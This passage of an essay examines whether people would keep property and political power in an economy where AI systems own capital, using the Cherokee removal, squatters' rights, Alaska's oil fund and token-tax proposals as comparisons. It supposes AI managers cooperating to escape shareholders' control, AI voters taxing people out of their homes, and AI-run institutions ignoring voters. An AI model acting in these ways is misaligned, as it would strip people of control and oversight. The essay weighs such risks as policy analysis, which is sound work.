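Assadi thinks removal was a mistake even from the government's point of view. President Thomas Jefferson had encouraged the Cherokee to farm so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. Jackson abandoned this policy, which Assadi blames on racism and on the government's inability to keep settlers out. He thinks abandoning it made other nations less willing to trust American promises and led to costlier wars. Jenkins and Gray (2023) partly support him. In *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, they found that ideology was the main influence on how House members voted. But in studies of Congress,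 "ideology" usually means a member's general position as judged from other votes, which can reflect economic interests as well as prejudice.

Removing Native nations cost more than 40 times the original estimate, according to an exhibit text on the history website Bunk. The text adds that the land became cotton plantations worked by enslaved people, and that Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per person than any other state. Gregg and Wishart estimate that taxpayers bore about 44 per cent of the total cost of removing the Cherokee. The planters and settlers who gained most could therefore leave others to pay much of the cost, so removal could benefit the people who demanded it even if it was a bad bargain for the country.

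The value of the land probably mattered too. Officials also urged Native people in Michigan to move west, but fewer settlers wanted their land, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 went.

The Cherokee case most seriously challenges Assadi's idea that owners would fear being next. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, found that settlers' property rights grew stronger as Americans increasingly disregarded those of Indigenous nations. White landowners could see that the government was taking land from a group they did not belong to, so they had little reason to worry. Other Native nations had good reason to fear being next but were not strong enough to stop the seizures. AI systems might likewise decide that only humans were at risk.

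Assadi could reply that Cherokee land belonged to a separate nation, whereas people and AI systems would own shares in the same companies. Taking only the humans' shares could be harder to do without frightening other shareholders. This difference makes it less likely that people would lose everything, but they could still lose part of what they own. Assadi calls Jefferson's plan economically rational, though not just, and it would have taken most of the Cherokee's land through sales that were partly forced. He also thinks that if people denied AI systems rights and then fought a war with them, people might end up like the Cherokee, with something but less than they were owed.

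### Owning capital without controlling it

Even if AI systems respected all human property, people might still lose control of the economy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (Beren, 2024), argues that rapid growth creates new kinds of wealth that existing owners only partly capture. Someone who owns shares in every listed company still owns none of the start-ups that may replace those companies. AI systems that were free to trade could keep some of the value they created, invest it and gradually build wealth of their own.

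Suppose existing owners capture 99 per cent of the economy's value in each round of growth, and newcomers get the rest. After $n$ rounds, the original owners' share is $0.99^n$, which falls to half after 69 rounds. If existing owners capture only half each time, the original owners' share falls to 3 per cent after five rounds. This calculation exaggerates how fast their share shrinks, because it assumes the whole economy is divided anew in every round, whereas much old property keeps its value.

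People could own a smaller share of the economy and still be richer. If the economy grew a hundredfold while their share fell from 100 to 3 per cent, they would have three times as much wealth as before. Beren expects what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which most people live better but have less influence.

Beren and Assadi therefore recommend opposite policies. Beren wants to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently. Assadi would let them earn and save, and accepts that they would eventually own most property. If he is wrong about how they would treat human owners, it would be hard to take that wealth back.

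Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an arrangement in between, in which AI systems run a company but identifiable people own it. The AI managers would need a secure digital certificate to sign a contract or spend the company's money, so courts could trace each action to the company and its owners. The main purpose is to make someone answerable when an AI system causes harm, but the arrangement would also keep legal ownership with people.

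Owning shares would do less to keep people in control of companies run by AI. As Beren points out, shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers who know more about the business than they do. AI managers could work much faster than human ones and might cooperate with one another, so owners could lose control well before they lost their shares.

### Taxing the use of AI

Most people do not own enough shares to live on, so they would need some other income. Governments could fund it by taxing AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, suggest a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. AI companies already charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold to a final user.

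The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, even if the company were abroad. This matters because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and multinationals can avoid ordinary profit taxes by moving profits to low-tax countries. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens and report them to the tax office. If the tax office couldn't get a reliable count, it would charge a rate based on typical use or inspect the system.

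Irwin and colleagues would not apply their token tax to AI that one business supplies to another, because they don't want to discourage investment. This would leave a large gap, since a company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax, although the government would lose the tax on the accountants' wages. The token tax would also miss people who run a model on their own computers, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

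They want governments to pass such laws soon, before income from AI turns them into the rentier states that Drago and Laine describe. This is sensible, because workers can press for a tax more effectively while employers and governments still need them.

A tax might also have to cover wealth that AI systems own. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that letting AI systems choose their work would make the economy grow faster. Even if AI systems consumed half of everything, people could still end up with more if the economy became more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The article proposes taxing large fortunes to address inequality, whether people or AI systems own them. But the more of the economy AI systems owned, the better able they might be to resist the tax.

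### Public funds and shares for citizens

A government could instead buy shares in AI companies, or require the companies to hand some over, and pay the income to its citizens. Alaska has done something similar with oil. Its Permanent Fund has invested part of the state's oil revenue since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half because of a budget shortfall, and the state supreme court upheld the cut in 2017.

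Citizens would have a stronger claim if they owned the shares themselves. But people short of money might soon sell them, as many Native families did with their land after allotment. A government could give every citizen a share that pays an income but cannot be sold or used as collateral. It would also matter whether the government could end the payments on its own. Quebec cannot do this with the Cree hunters' payments, but Nepal can with the Raute allowance.

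Ownership of AI companies is concentrated. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it, a non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent, and employees and other investors held most of the rest. Ordinary people own shares in listed companies such as Microsoft and Google through their pensions, but the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares held by households.

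A national fund could spread this wealth more widely within the United States, but most countries have no leading AI company to take shares in. Their governments would have to buy shares in foreign ones at market prices, which would be hardest for the poorest countries. A tax on the use of AI could be more practical for those countries.

### Votes and courts

In the same years that the Cherokee lost their land despite a favourable court ruling, white squatters who had settled illegally got the law changed in their favour. Many settlers could not afford public land, which in 1820 cost at least $100 in cash, when a farm worker in Massachusetts earned about $1 a day. Thousands moved onto land they did not own, some of it still belonging to Native nations. Congress had authorised the army to remove squatters in 1807, but presidents seldom ordered it to. As the squatters grew in number, they and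 their supporters pressed Congress to change the law. In 1841 it gave squatters on public land the first right to buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price.

Most white men could vote by then, but the Cherokee could not vote in Georgia or national elections, so politicians had a reason to please the squatters and hardly any to protect the Cherokee. The vote might protect people who lost their work to AI better than a deed to land would.

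People who cannot vote can still keep their property if they are useful. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and many immigrants cannot vote, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would drive away their business. They think the same incentive could protect AI systems that cannot vote. It would do little to protect people who owned property but contributed nothing else, so those people would have more need of political power.

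Beren expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, because states have become stronger and welfare programmes larger. People's political power could shrink if AI systems could vote, especially if they could also copy themselves. AI voters could force people out of their homes without confiscating them, by raising the tax on land until most people couldn't pay it, much as American counties took allotted land from Native owners who fell behind on their taxes. Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems reproduce freely, but take no firm position on letting them vote.

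Letting only humans vote would not be enough to protect them, because voters and judges depend on others to carry out their decisions. Swedish officials stopped selling hunting permits after the Girjas judgment, but Georgia and President Jackson ignored a Supreme Court ruling and suffered little for it. If AI systems ran the tax office, the police and the courts' records, voters would need a way to find out whether those systems were obeying them and to replace any that were not.

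India's constitution guaranteed payments to the country's former princes, but elected politicians ended them after little more than twenty years, so a constitutional guarantee alone may not protect people's income. However, the princes were only a few hundred families, and ending their payments was popular. People who had lost their work to AI could be most of the electorate, so they would have a good chance of defending their payments as long as elections were fair.

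### Doing without AI suppliers

Votes and income would count for less if people could not manage without a few AI companies. In *The Enclosure of the Mind*, Scott Timcke argues that these companies keep prices low and accept large losses so that customers will depend on them. Railways, telephone networks and online platforms also expanded this way, and many people realized only later how much they relied on them. Low prices do not prove that a company plans to trap its customers, since competition can also keep prices down. Even so, customers could lose their alternatives while the service is still cheap.

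A hospital that uses AI has the same interest in having several suppliers as the Ainu had in having several buyers for their salmon. It can protect itself by keeping its records in a form that any supplier's system can read. It could also run a freely available model on its own computers, though it would still have to buy chips and electricity.

Changing suppliers would not help if they all raised prices or failed at once. The hospital would then need doctors who could still diagnose patients without AI. Keeping up that skill would cost money every year and might look wasteful while the AI worked well. The BaYaka family that planted a garden far from the village accepted a similar burden to depend less on the farmers.

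To refuse an AI company's terms, a country would need doctors, but it would also have to be able to grow food, run its power stations and pay its citizens without that company's systems for at least a few months. Many poorer countries already have to rent advanced computing power from abroad, so several might do better to share one computing centre than to build one each. The centre could run freely available models for public services. But models that people run for themselves are the hardest to tax, so a country that relied on them widely would have to fund some of its citizens' income from other sources.

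Such alternatives would protect people mainly as customers. They could keep a hospital's costs down, but they would not give a laid-off accountant anything to sell. The accountant would still need an income that did not depend on work, or enough land and energy to live on.
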